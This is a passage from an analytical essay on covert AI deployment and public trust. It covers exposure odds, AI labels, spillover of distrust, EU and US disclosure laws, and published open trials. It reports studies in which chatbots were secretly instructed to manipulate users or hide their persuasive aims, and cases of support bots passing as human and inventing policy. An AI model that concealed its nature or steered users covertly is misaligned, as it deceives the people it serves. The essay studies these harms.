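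The chance of exposure also depends on how much a deployer uses its AI. Suppose one chat in 10,000 leads a customer to expose the AI publicly, and one exposure is enough for everyone to find out. A small firm with 1,000 chats then has about a 10% chance of being exposed, while a large firm with 10,000 chats has about a 63% chance. If both had the bank's threshold of 33%, the small firm would hide its AI and the large one would disclose. If the AI became ten times harder to catch, the large firm's chance would fall to about 10%, and it would have the same incentive to hide as the small firm had.

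The CDC experiment gives a rough estimate of a real threshold. With a disclosure penalty of 0.01 and an exposure penalty of 0.51, hiding AI would protect the agency's trustworthiness only if the chance of exposure were below about 2%. But the estimate of the disclosure penalty is imprecise. It could plausibly be as high as 0.17, which would raise the threshold to about a third. Thresholds will also differ between deployers, since a therapist probably has much more to lose from exposure than a radio station.

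The formula includes only trust, but many deployers care more about sales. In the sales calls, the purchases lost by disclosing the bot at the start could easily outweigh a small chance of scandal. A deployer can also avoid both penalties by not using AI, although it then gives up whatever the AI would have saved.

Raising the chance of exposure can make hiding AI use less attractive. In their University of Arizona essay, Schilke and Reimann suggest that the threat of exposure can make people comply with disclosure rules if organisations enforce them strictly, for example with AI detectors. This is sound in principle, but a detector that wrongly flags human work can penalise people who never used AI as if they had been caught hiding it. The incentive to disclose depends on the difference between an AI user's chance of being caught and an honest writer's chance of being falsely accused, so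 a less accurate detector could raise both without helping much.

### When less trust is more accurate

In the CDC experiment, readers who found the posts less credible were reacting to a false label. These were ordinary CDC posts and, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had used AI to make them. The readers' loss of trust was therefore mistaken, but some extra caution is reasonable where AI does make more errors than people.

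A label can also lower trust in true and false stories by about the same amount, as the experiments described by UVA Darden found. Suppose readers believe 70% of true stories and 40% of false ones, and an AI label lowers both figures by 10 points. If 90 of 100 labelled stories are true, the label reduces the number that readers judge correctly from 69 to 61. If only 10 are true, it raises the number from 61 to 69. Because the label doesn't help readers tell true stories from false ones, it improves their overall accuracy when most AI stories are false and reduces it when most are true.

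In an experiment in China, a warning that posts were AI-generated made false posts more credible and true posts less so. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, asked 433 people to rate eight AI-written posts about health and food safety, half of them false. Some posts carried a red warning that they had been "detected as being generated by AI". On a five-point scale, the warning lowered the credibility of true posts by 0.21 points and raised that of false posts by about 0.71. People found the true posts about 0.84 points more credible than the false ones when there was no warning, but no longer distinguished between them when there was one.

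Lin and Zhang suggest that readers think of AI as objective, which makes false claims seem factual, but also as cold, which makes good explanations less convincing. This seems a little too convenient, since it isn't clear why objectivity would help only the false posts. The study also used just eight posts on two topics, so I would not expect the result to hold everywhere. But it does show that a warning can change people's trust a great deal without making it more accurate.

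Judging someone less honest because they disclosed using AI is harder to justify. Suppose 60 of 100 job applicants use AI for their cover letters and 10 of them say so. Of the 90 who say nothing, 50 (about 56%) also used it. An employer who marks down the 10 and assumes the other 90 wrote their own letters will wrongly credit 50 applicants with working alone, and will penalise the only AI users who were open about it. The employer has a better reason to doubt the honesty of an applicant who is found out, especially one who had denied using AI, but being found out is not evidence that the letter was bad.

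## Does distrust spread beyond the organisation that hid the AI, and does it last?

Distrust seems to spread from one AI system to others, and suspicion of bots often falls on ordinary people. It is much less clear how much of this happens because organisations hide AI, or how long it lasts. The experiments below measured trust within a single session. Organisations whose hidden AI was exposed mostly kept their customers or found new ones, where data is publicly available.

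Distrust can spill over to other AI systems, to other organisations, and to people who used no AI. Suppose a customer learns that Maya, her internet provider's support agent, is software. She may then expect her bank's chatbot to make similar mistakes, suspect the bank of hiding AI too, or decide that Daniel, a bank employee who types his own answers, is a bot.

### Other AI systems

People generalise more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's, according to Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*. In one of their 13 studies, participants read about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly home care fell from 56 hours to 32 after a recalculation. Those told that an algorithm had made the decision rated how likely an algorithm doing the same job in Kentucky was to make a mistake, and those told that a person had made it rated a person in the same job. The average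 rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person on a seven-point scale. Similar studies found a gap of about half a point in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked in technology.

These studies had no control group that read about no failure, so participants may already have thought that algorithms were worse at the job. A later study makes that less likely, because the gap disappeared when the article explained that such algorithms, or such people, varied a lot. If participants had simply disliked algorithms, this explanation should not have helped. In another study, people rated algorithms as more alike than human workers (5.60 against 4.46), and this accounted for about 70% of the gap. Scores on a 16-question test about AI made no difference.

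Longoni and colleagues call this overgeneralising, because government agencies buy or build their systems separately. That criticism is weaker for today's chatbots, since many companies use the same few language models. If Maya invents a policy, a bank's chatbot running on the same model might do so too. But a mistake caused by an old price list gives no reason to distrust the bank's chatbot. Customers usually can't tell which kind of mistake Maya made.

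The participants always knew when an algorithm had failed. Concealment might delay this kind of spillover, because a customer who thinks Maya is a careless employee has no reason to doubt other chatbots. Once the customer learns that Maya is a chatbot, she may hold all of Maya's past mistakes against AI at once.

An October 2026 experiment, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues), examined dishonesty as well as competence. In it, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on subjects such as managing money. They knew they were talking to AI, but not that the researchers had told it to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky financial decisions. This was not covert deployment, because only the AI's aim was hidden.

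After the chatbot's third reply, 238 of the participants began to see warnings that named its manipulative tactics and possible hidden motives. On a 100-point scale, these participants moved 3.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 15.3 points for the others. The researchers then told everyone about the chatbot's hidden aim and repeated some earlier questions about AI assistants in general.

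| View of AI assistants in general (1–7) | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| They give useful, competent advice | 5.26 → 5.04 | 5.22 → 4.84 |
| They have users' best interests in mind | 4.60 → 4.54 | 4.61 → 4.18 |
| They are honest about what they are trying to do | 5.03 → 4.52 | 4.83 → 4.26 |
| I would act on their advice without checking | 3.29 → 2.99 | 3.47 → 3.07 |

Every rating fell, although the drop from 4.60 to 4.54 could easily be due to chance. In both groups, belief in AI's honesty fell more than belief in its competence, as one would expect after a deception. People still rated AI assistants as slightly more honest than not.

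Smith and colleagues conclude that meeting a manipulative chatbot eroded trust in AI generally. The experiment can't quite show that, because nobody talked to an honest chatbot for comparison. Participants had also all learned that the study was about manipulation before they answered the second set of questions, and that alone could have lowered their ratings. Some loss of trust would also be reasonable, since they had just learned how easily someone can give a chatbot a hidden aim.

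Most of the distrust seems to have stayed with the chatbot itself. Participants who saw the warnings rated its sincerity 1.62 points lower than the others did, while their rating of AI assistants' honesty in general fell by 0.57. This comparison is rough because the two questions differ.

### Other organisations

None of these experiments tested whether catching one company hiding its use of AI makes people doubt another company's honesty. The Kentucky algorithm belonged to a different state government, but participants judged only whether it would make mistakes.

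Longoni and colleagues also cite research on brand scandals, in which people responded less negatively to a company when an algorithm caused the harm than when a person did. An AI failure could therefore damage AI's reputation more and the company's less. I don't expect companies to get the same leniency for hiding the AI, because people made that decision.

It is reasonable for some distrust to spread from one organisation to others. Suppose a customer thinks it equally likely that 60% of banks hide AI or that only 10% do. She therefore puts the chance that her own bank hides AI at 35%, the average of the two. She then picks another bank at random and finds that it hides AI.

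Chance that hiding is common: 60 ÷ (60 + 10) ≈ 86%
Chance that her own bank hides AI: (86% × 60%) + (14% × 10%) ≈ 53%

Her suspicion should rise from 35% to 53%, even though she has learned nothing about her own bank. But she would usually hear about the other bank from the news, not from a random check. With hundreds of banks to look at, journalists could probably find one that hides AI even if the practice were rare, so a single story should hardly change her mind. If it still raises her suspicion to 53%, she is probably being unfair to her bank.

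### People who used no AI

In 2019, Jakesch and colleagues found that people trusted Airbnb hosts less if they believed AI had written the hosts' profiles, but only when they thought they were looking at a mixture of AI-written and human-written profiles. Exposing hidden AI in an online community could have a similar effect, because people who had assumed that every member was human would learn that the community was mixed. Readers would then have a reason to judge which members might be AI, and they would sometimes be wrong.

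Twitter users were already doing this sorting with Botometer, a free website that estimated how likely an account was to be automated, on a scale from 0 to 1. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) analysed the site's records from September 2020 to June 2023. After removing bulk searches, Elmas had about 1.2 million checks of 834,749 accounts.

Most of those accounts looked fairly ordinary. Their median Botometer score was 0.35, and only 16.5% scored 0.8 or more, the usual threshold for calling an account bot-like. The typical checked account was nearly four years old, about twice the age of the typical account in a comparison sample, and had more followers. People often checked accounts that posted about politics or cryptocurrency. They seldom checked fans of Korean pop music, who post a lot and repeat themselves, perhaps because Botometer's mostly English-speaking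 users rarely saw those accounts.

Checking an account with Botometer is not the same as accusing it of being a bot, and a low score may reassure the person who checked. Botometer's scores can also be wrong. Still, the suspicions had some basis, since accounts that at least five people checked on the same day had a median score of 0.63. Twitter, now X, eventually suspended 22.3% of these accounts, compared with an estimated 12.9% of checked accounts in general.

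Still, being suspected of being a bot can be unpleasant. Visitors to Botometer could label an account as a bot, a human or a mixture, and 62% of the 5,710 responses were "human". Nearly 88% of the explanations for that answer relied on claims about identity, such as owning the account or knowing its owner. These visitors chose to respond, so the percentages don't show how often people felt wronged. Elmas also cites earlier research which found that Twitter users increasingly called people bots to discredit them in political arguments, an accusation they could make without believing it.

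These records provide little evidence that publicity about bots makes people more suspicious of one another. In August 2022, while Elon Musk's legal fight over the number of bots on Twitter was in the news, 217 people checked Musk's account in one day. Over the whole period, checks were more common when more people searched Google for "twitter bots" (a correlation of 0.41). But month-to-month changes in the two were almost unrelated (−0.04), so something else may have kept both high in the same periods.

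Even well-meant AI help might make people in mental health communities doubt one another. In *PEERPEN*, Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people to answer real posts from such communities using a tool that could draft a reply or improve one they had written. Some participants feared that if the tool became common, readers would doubt every reply, including those written without it. One imagined members wondering, "Am I talking to a person, or just a bot?" Kim and colleagues call this spread of doubt authorship spillover.

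The participants were predicting it, since no community had adopted the tool. Being interviewed about AI writing may also have prompted worries that would not occur to someone reading a forum. But some people who disliked the idea of AI-written support refused to take part, so the sample probably left out those with the strongest objections. The participants' concern is plausible because it doesn't depend on the AI writing badly. Readers who value a reply because somebody took the time to write it lose some of that value when they can't tell whether a person wrote it.

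While AI-written replies are rare, most suspicion may fall on people who write their own. Suppose AI wrote 100 of a forum's 1,000 comments, and readers suspected AI as often as the LinkedIn readers did (in 43% of AI-altered posts and 22% of untouched ones). They would suspect 43 of the AI comments and 198 of the human ones.

AI comments under suspicion: 100 × 43% = 43
Human comments under suspicion: 900 × 22% = 198
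Share of suspected comments that people wrote: 198 ÷ 241 ≈ 82%

If AI wrote half the comments, the share would fall to about 34%. Forum readers who aren't looking for AI would suspect fewer comments, both AI-written and human-written, but people who have just read about a hidden AI might well start looking.

Labels can shift trust in the other direction. Elmas cites a 2026 experiment in which labelling AI content made it seem less authentic but made nearby unlabelled content seem more authentic. This helps both people who wrote their own posts and those who used AI without labelling it.

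### After the headlines

Online attention can fade quickly. When at least five people checked the same Twitter account in a day, users mentioned that account 5.5 times as often as usual on average. This fell to 3.3 times the next day and 1.6 times a week later. About a quarter of the accounts produced most of the increase, and few involved a company hiding a chatbot, but the decline illustrates why anger in the first week is a poor predictor of what people do later.

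Cursor kept growing after customers learned that its support agent was a bot. Its maker, Anysphere, announced annualised revenue of more than $500 million in June 2025, two months after the incident, and more than $1 billion that November. So the incident didn't stop new customers from arriving, but their sign-ups could have hidden the loss of angry existing customers. A better test would compare cancellation rates among customers who had heard about the bot and similar customers who hadn't. Even then, the false policy might explain any difference better than the hidden AI.

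CNET's reputation suffered for longer, at least among people who check sources carefully. By early 2024, a year after its AI-written finance articles were exposed, Wikipedia's editors had stopped treating the site as a generally reliable source, largely because of those articles. The editors were also reacting to errors in the articles, so concealment doesn't fully explain this lasting change in behaviour.

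CNET's sale price is less informative because it doesn't show how many readers left because of the AI. Ziff Davis reportedly paid a little over $100 million for CNET in 2024, and Red Ventures had paid $500 million for the CNET group in 2020. But Red Ventures had sold several of the group's other websites by then, and online publishers had plenty of other problems.

Researchers secretly tested AI arguments on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. Weekly posts, replies from established members and accusations of AI use would measure distrust there better than the number of members, because people can stop posting without leaving. The researchers' accounts may have added to the activity before the experiment was exposed, so a count should exclude them.

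The experiment affected people who had nothing to do with it. Within weeks, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the site would work with outside companies to check that users were human. Even if the forum is as busy as ever, its members may face more checks.

Similarly, CADA, the Sydney radio station with an AI host, showed no sign of large audience losses seven months after the exposure. But all of these deployers survived long enough for people to keep writing about them. A small company that lost half its customers might have closed without much notice.

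Surveys can overstate how common lasting changes in behaviour are. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI Agent* (Tangermann, 2026) reported a poll of 1,001 Americans in which more than half said they would give an automated system only three minutes before walking away. The poll did not measure whether they actually did. Parloa, which sells AI customer-service agents, commissioned it.

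The poll's respondents also complained about things that had little to do with concealment. About 26% chose a bot that didn't understand them as their biggest annoyance, slightly more than chose long waits. About 85% said they would probably accept an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten. Many may be tired of bad chatbots that they immediately recognized as bots.

### Public opinion

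Americans have a fairly low opinion of AI, but surveys can't show how much of this is due to covert deployment. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults. Forty per cent expected AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive effect. About 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 71% thought it would make their personal information less secure.

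In both 2024 and 2026, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The exposures at Cursor, CADA and r/ChangeMyView all happened between those surveys but had no obvious effect on the national figure. Most Americans may never have heard of them.

The total held steady, but the share with little or no confidence rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats and fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans. Learning that a support agent was a bot would presumably annoy people in both parties, so politics probably explains these changes better than concealment does.

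Distrust hasn't kept people from using AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, although Pew had changed the wording of the question. Adults under 30 were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society, even though younger adults use chatbots more than older ones.

*Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026), a comparison of Denmark and Romania, also found that greater use of AI doesn't necessarily come with greater trust. It reports that 48.4% of Danes and 17.8% of Romanians had used generative AI in the previous three months, the highest and lowest shares in the European Union. Yet Romanians trusted AI slightly more, scoring 4.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.8 for Danes. Romania's sample contained more graduates, which may explain some of the difference.

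Danes trust their institutions much more than Romanians do. In spring 2026, 67% of Danes and 25% of Romanians tended to trust their parliament. That general trust doesn't seem to carry over to AI. Romanians were more likely than Danes to consider existing laws and safeguards adequate (47% against 36%). In data from many countries, trust in AI was most closely tied to confidence in the way companies and governments develop and regulate it.

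Neither the Danish–Romanian comparison nor the Pew report measured how often people had discovered hidden AI, so they can't show that Danes trust AI less because they have discovered more of it. The trust figures for Denmark and Romania also date from November 2024 to January 2025, before the exposures at Cursor, CADA and r/ChangeMyView. And with only two countries, almost any difference between them could explain the gap in trust.

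People may distrust AI for many other reasons, such as fear of losing their jobs, bad answers they have received, or worry about scams and fake videos. Asking them whether a hidden AI had ever fooled them would not show whether that caused their distrust, because people who already distrust AI are probably more likely to look for hidden AI and to think they have found it. A survey could then find a strong link between distrust and discovering hidden AI even if the discoveries had no effect on trust.

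### Isolating the effect of concealment

A study would need to vary only whether the deployer hid the AI. Researchers could recruit people who agree in advance to some deception and have them all chat with the same AI support agent. They would randomly assign some to see an AI label at the start and others to learn afterwards, from a news report, that the agent was an AI. Everyone would rate other companies before the chat and again at the end.

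effect of concealment = change after exposure − change after disclosure

If trust in other companies fell by 6 points after exposure and 2 points after disclosure, concealment would account for 4 points of the fall. Without the disclosure group, the researchers would attribute all 6 points to concealment.

Another group should chat with a human contractor who uses a false name, and learn of the deception afterwards. If their trust in other companies also fell by 6 points, people would be objecting to deception in general rather than to hidden AI specifically. The researchers should also have the agent give a wrong answer to half of each group, to separate the effect of concealment from the effect of error.

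The researchers would have to ask about each kind of spillover separately. Participants could rate how accurate another company's chatbot is, how honest that company is, and how likely an unlabelled message is to come from a person. To see whether any distrust lasts, the researchers could give participants a real choice six months later, such as whether to use another company's chatbot or wait ten minutes for a human.

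Detecting spillover would take a lot of people, because the effect is probably small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, a study needs about 1,570 people in each. With six groups (three kinds of agent, each with and without an error) and half the participants dropping out before the six-month follow-up, the researchers would have to recruit nearly 19,000 people. The manipulation experiment had about 240 people in each group, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.25 standard deviations or more.

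## Can disclosure rules and open trials keep trust calibrated?

Disclosure rules can correct part of the distortion in trust that hidden AI causes, because people learn more accurately from experience when they know which conversations were with AI. But current rules leave out most AI that works behind a human representative, and knowing that something is AI doesn't tell people how often it is wrong. They could learn that from open trials if deployers published the results.

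### The European rules

Calibrated trust is an official aim in the European Union. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that people who know they are dealing with AI can "calibrate their trust in the content accordingly".

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. A provider is whoever develops the system or puts it into service under its own name. A July 2026 amendment to the Act delayed only one part of Article 50, giving providers of older systems until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to AI output. That deadline has also passed.

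Providers needn't tell people they are dealing with AI if this is already obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The European Commission interprets this exception narrowly in its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). It accepts the exception for a coding assistant that only professional developers can use, but not for a helpdesk chatbot whose replies people may mistake for a human's, even if most people know chatbots exist.

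An AI phone agent must therefore identify itself as AI at the start of the call, and again if someone asks. A distinctive tone, the word "assistant" or a clause in the terms and conditions is not enough. An agent that makes bookings must also disclose whom it is acting for. Duplex's early opening line, that it was calling from Google for a client, would fail both requirements. The machine that called Bouchon Racine and disclosed that it was AI only when asked would also fail both if the restaurant were in Paris instead of London.

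The answer is different for an AI-drafted email that a person sends. The European Commission doesn't treat this as direct interaction with AI if the sender has properly reviewed the text, and the rule on published text doesn't cover private correspondence. A company can't escape the duty to disclose just because an employee could have stepped in. But an outsider can hardly tell whether an employee who sends 60 replies an hour has read them. The therapist who messaged Hope about her dog probably wouldn't have had to label the message either.

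An AI-written article needs a label if it informs the public on a matter of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility. The reviewer has to check the facts, and a spell-check or a quick approval doesn't count. The rule doesn't cover novels. CNET's finance explainers would have been a hard case, because editors had approved all of them, yet CNET later corrected more than half. That suggests the reviews were often superficial, but careful editors miss errors too, so a regulator would have to work out whether the editors had checked the facts.

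The AI Act gives no testing exemption to a company that tries out an unlabelled agent on real customers, but it excludes systems that researchers develop and use solely for science. The guidelines give the example of a study of whether people can tell AI speech from human speech. An experiment like the one on r/ChangeMyView might therefore fall outside Article 50, although research ethics and data protection rules would still apply.

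### American state laws

California has had a bot law since 2019. CalMatters summarises it as a ban on using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity for purposes such as selling them something. The law covers only online communication and requires an intent to deceive, so it wouldn't apply to an AI phone agent. A separate rule, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, requires callers who play a prerecorded message to say if its voice is artificial. It isn't clear that a live conversation with an AI counts as a prerecorded message.

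A California law, AB 1609, fills part of this gap from 1 January 2027. It applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, they must disclose when a customer is dealing with a chatbot. If the customer asks for a human during business hours, the business must make a good-faith effort to provide one within 15 minutes, or book an appointment within one business day. *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the law covers phone calls as well as chats.

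The right to reach a human may matter as much to customers as the label. Cursor's customers kept complaining about Sam after the company labelled its replies, because they still couldn't reach a human. Cursor's maker, with more than $1 billion in annualised revenue, would probably now be covered, but the restaurant that used Theo almost certainly wouldn't be.

The legislature softened the bill before passing it. The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticized a draft for giving companies only five minutes to find a human and for gaps in enforcement. The size of the fines is unclear from published summaries. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) gives a maximum of $5,000 per violation, while GovBuddy's *AB 1609* mentions penalties of up to $10,000.

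Maine passed a simpler law in 2025. If a business of any size uses a chatbot in a way that might mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, the business must clearly tell the consumer that it isn't. Utah's law, as amended the same year, generally requires a business to disclose generative AI only if a customer clearly asks. Members of licensed professions must also disclose it at the start of high-risk interactions, such as when an AI collects health information and gives medical advice. Only about a third of people asked directly even when researchers had told them to find out, and models often give evasive answers, so Utah's general rule will inform far fewer customers than Maine's.

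| Law | AI phone agent | AI-drafted email sent by a person | AI-written news article |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | Must identify itself at the start | No label if properly reviewed | Label, unless a person reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility |
| California, bot law | Not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| California, AB 1609 (from January 2027) | Large businesses must disclose it and offer a human | Probably not covered | Not covered |
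| Maine | Notice if consumers might be misled | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Utah | Disclosure if asked, or at the start in some professional services | Probably not covered | Not covered |

None of these laws clearly requires a label on the email, so a deployer can legally hide its AI by having an employee press "send". This may well improve the service if the employee reads the drafts, but customers still won't learn how reliable the AI is.

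### What an identity label can do

A label helps mainly by making people about as likely to recognize AI after a good conversation as after a bad one. Maya, the AI support agent in the earlier example, failed in 20 of 1,000 chats. When customers weren't told she was an AI, they recognized it in so few of the good chats that she appeared to fail 51% of the time. If 95% of customers noticed a label, however the chat went, she would appear to fail 2% of the time, which is her actual failure rate.

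Known failures: 20 × 95% = 19
Known successes: 980 × 95% = 931
Perceived failure rate: 19 ÷ 950 = 2%

This is the true rate, even though 50 customers missed the label. Some bias would return if people were more likely to forget the label after an uneventful chat. If 90% of customers remembered it after a failure and only 45% after a success, Maya would appear to fail about 4% of the time, which is twice the true rate but far below 51%.

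Customers can't tell from an AI label how reliable the AI is. Two internet providers could put the same notice above their chats even if one provider's AI failed 2% of the time and the other's 20%. A customer who has six chats a year would learn the difference slowly, because she would have about an 89% chance of a year without failures with the better AI (0.98⁶) and a 26% chance with the worse one (0.8⁶). She also wouldn't count wrong answers she never discovered, or know that the AI handled questions about passwords well but often got fees wrong.

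### Disclosing the purpose as well

A label also doesn't reveal what the deployer wants the AI to achieve. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports an experiment from the week before Article 50 took effect, in which 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot about one of 60 policy issues. The researchers had told the chatbot to argue for a particular position using facts and evidence, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. All participants knew the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy.

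One group saw no label. Another saw a prominent AI label before the chat and a banner throughout it. The last group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. The table shows how far participants moved towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale.

| What participants saw | Average shift |
|---|---|
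| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no meaningful difference. The researchers could rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. But disclosing the purpose and instructions cut the shift roughly in half. It also made people rate the conversation as more manipulative and favour stronger penalties for the campaign, though it didn't make them noticeably angrier.

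The label probably had so little effect because nearly everyone recognized the chatbot as AI without it. The result doesn't show that labels are useless when a voice on the phone passes for human. In the sales calls described earlier, customers might otherwise have taken the bot for a person, and identifying it at the start had a very large effect.

In the unlabelled group, 29.5% falsely remembered seeing a label, so a company that relies on customers' memories to show that its notices work could overestimate how many people noticed them. If 60% of its customers said they remembered the label, and those who had missed it misremembered at the same rate, only about 43% would have noticed it.

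The researchers lean toward having regulators require deployers to disclose their purposes, but a plain statement of purpose might have a smaller effect than the disclosure in the experiment. Participants also learned that the chatbot had been told to hide its goal, which would make most people suspicious, and an honest campaign wouldn't give that instruction. The experiment measured persuasion rather than accuracy, so if the chatbot's facts were right and its position was sensible, people who resisted it were not necessarily better calibrated. Deployers can also misstate their purposes, so the researchers want these disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

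### Labelled tomatoes and unlabelled soya

Genetically modified (GM) food offers some evidence of how labels affect public opinion over years rather than minutes. In February 1996, the British supermarket chains Sainsbury's and Safeway began selling tomato purée made from GM tomatoes. The cans were clearly labelled and cost less by weight than ordinary purée. Bruening and Lyons (2000), in *The case of the FLAVR SAVR tomato*, report that shoppers had bought more than 1.8 million cans by early 1999.

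GM soya arrived from the United States late in 1996. Suppliers had mixed it with ordinary soya, an ingredient in many processed foods, so shoppers couldn't tell which products contained it. Campaigners objected to the lack of choice as well as to possible risks. By 1999 public opposition was so strong that supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products, and the tomato purée went off sale as well.

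Companies' openness may partly explain why people accepted the purée and rebelled against GM soya, but the two products also differed in other ways. Shoppers got cheaper purée, while the benefits of GM soya went mostly to farmers. The British government had announced a probable link between mad cow disease and a fatal human illness in March 1996, which damaged trust in official assurances about food. In 1998 a scientist said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats, and sales of the purée fell after that. Its label didn't protect it once the public had turned against GM food. An honest AI deployer could likewise suffer from other companies' scandals.

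Vermont provides better evidence because researchers could compare it with the rest of the United States. It was the only state where mandatory GM labels took effect. They began in July 2016, and a federal law overrode them later that month. In *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018) compared surveys from before and after the labels appeared. Opposition to GM food fell by 19% in Vermont relative to the change elsewhere. Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that labels may give consumers a sense of control, which makes a risk seem smaller.

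The Vermont result is encouraging because it suggests that labels may not put people off permanently. Laboratory studies of AI disclosure mostly measure first reactions, and people might get used to AI labels as Vermonters apparently did to GM labels. But the Vermont law was in force for only a few weeks, though some labels stayed on packets longer, and something else in the state might have changed people's minds.

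There are also good reasons to doubt that AI would follow the same pattern. Scientists broadly agree that the GM foods on sale are as safe as their conventional equivalents, so less opposition probably meant more accurate opinions. AI systems differ much more from one another, so a label that made people relax about all of them would increase overtrust in the bad ones. People who eat GM soya also notice no ill effects, whereas chatbot users do run into errors. Finally, neither case isolates the effect of a company getting caught. In Vermont, the comparison was between labels and no labels.

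### Publishing the results of open trials

Utah has begun an open trial of AI in a setting where errors could harm people. In October 2026, Becker's Hospital Review reported that the state had approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

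Physicians supervise it less closely as it treats more people:

- **First 100 patients:** a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it.
- **Up to the 500th patient:** the AI prescribes on its own, and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards.
- **After that:** a physician checks a weekly sample.

This gives the deployer and the state much of what a hidden trial would, without deceiving anyone about who is prescribing. But the public will learn little about the AI's reliability unless someone publishes the results. If the AI reached its 501st patient, people might infer that it hadn't done badly, but they wouldn't know whether physicians had rejected one prescription or 40.

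The most useful figure from the first stage would be the share of prescriptions that the physician changed or refused. Patients can't observe this, because they receive only what the physician has approved. The later reviews would show how often the AI made mistakes when no physician checked its prescriptions first.

Small trials can miss serious problems even when they turn up no errors. If the physician found no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, since an AI with that rate would write 100 prescriptions without an error about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). After 500 prescriptions without an error, the rate could still plausibly be as high as about 0.6%. Weekly samples are more useful for catching a decline. If an update raised the error rate to 5%, a sample of 20 would contain at least one error about 64% of the time.

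An error rate also means little unless the deployer explains how it was measured. Presto left its workers abroad out of its figures, and Jill Watson answered only the questions for which its confidence was highest. A good report would include the cases the AI passed to a human, the corrections people made, the seriousness of the errors and the version of the model. Ideally, it would also give the error rate of human professionals on similar cases. An outside reviewer should do the counting, or at least check it.

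Even in a good report, agreement between the AI and physicians wouldn't prove that the AI was right, because physicians can be wrong and may go along with the AI's choice if they see it first. Success with acne creams would also be weak evidence that an AI could prescribe heart medication well.

The same approach would work for a support chat. Maya's provider could label it as an AI, have staff approve its first few hundred answers, and publish its accuracy by topic. If the chat window had shown that Maya was right about passwords 98% of the time but about fees only 62%, the customer who asked about her cancellation fee would have known to check the answer. Few companies would want to display the 62%, so they would probably send fee questions to a person instead. That would also have saved the customer from the mistake.

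Publishing errors could make people trust the AI too little because of algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Publishing the human error rate alongside the AI's might help, though the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues suggest it wouldn't fully solve the problem. A table of numbers may be less off-putting than watching mistakes happen one by one, but that would need testing.

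### The costs of labelling

The most immediate drawback is the disclosure penalty, which affects companies whether or not their AI works well. A law that makes everyone disclose can reduce the competitive disadvantage, but only among companies that obey it. Under California's revenue threshold, a large company may also have to label an AI that a smaller rival can leave unlabelled.

People may also stop noticing labels. The European Commission warns of "banner blindness" and considers one prominent notice enough for most conversations, but it expects reminders in riskier ones, such as those about health or financial advice. This seems a sensible compromise, because people who saw a notice on every spell-checked message would learn to ignore the one that matters. The persuasion experiment can't show how quickly people stop noticing labels, since each participant had only one conversation.

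Enforcement could be a bigger problem. Breaches of Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. But a fine deters a company only if it expects to be caught. If a company gained €2 million by hiding its AI and risked a €15 million fine, hiding it would still be profitable on average, leaving aside damage to its reputation, unless the chance of being fined were above about 13% (2 ÷ 15). Anyone can complain to the authorities, but customers who think the AI is a person have no reason to.

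Regulators can check phone agents and chatbots without waiting for complaints. For example, they can ring a hundred helplines, listen to the opening line and ask whether they are talking to AI. Checking whether an editor reviewed an article is much harder, because the evidence is in drafts and records inside the newsroom. Disclosure rules are therefore likely to work better for conversations than for published text.

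Patchy labelling can also mislead people about unlabelled content. Suppose AI helped write 90 of 1,000 newspaper articles, close to the share that Russell and colleagues found. If publishers labelled 81 of the 90, only 9 of the 919 unlabelled articles (1%) would involve AI, and readers could fairly safely treat a missing label as a sign of human writing. But only 7 of the 200 flagged articles that the researchers checked manually disclosed AI use. At that rate, publishers would label about 3 of the 90, and AI would have helped write nearly 9% of the unlabelled articles. Readers who assumed that humans wrote all of those without AI would become more confident but hardly better informed.

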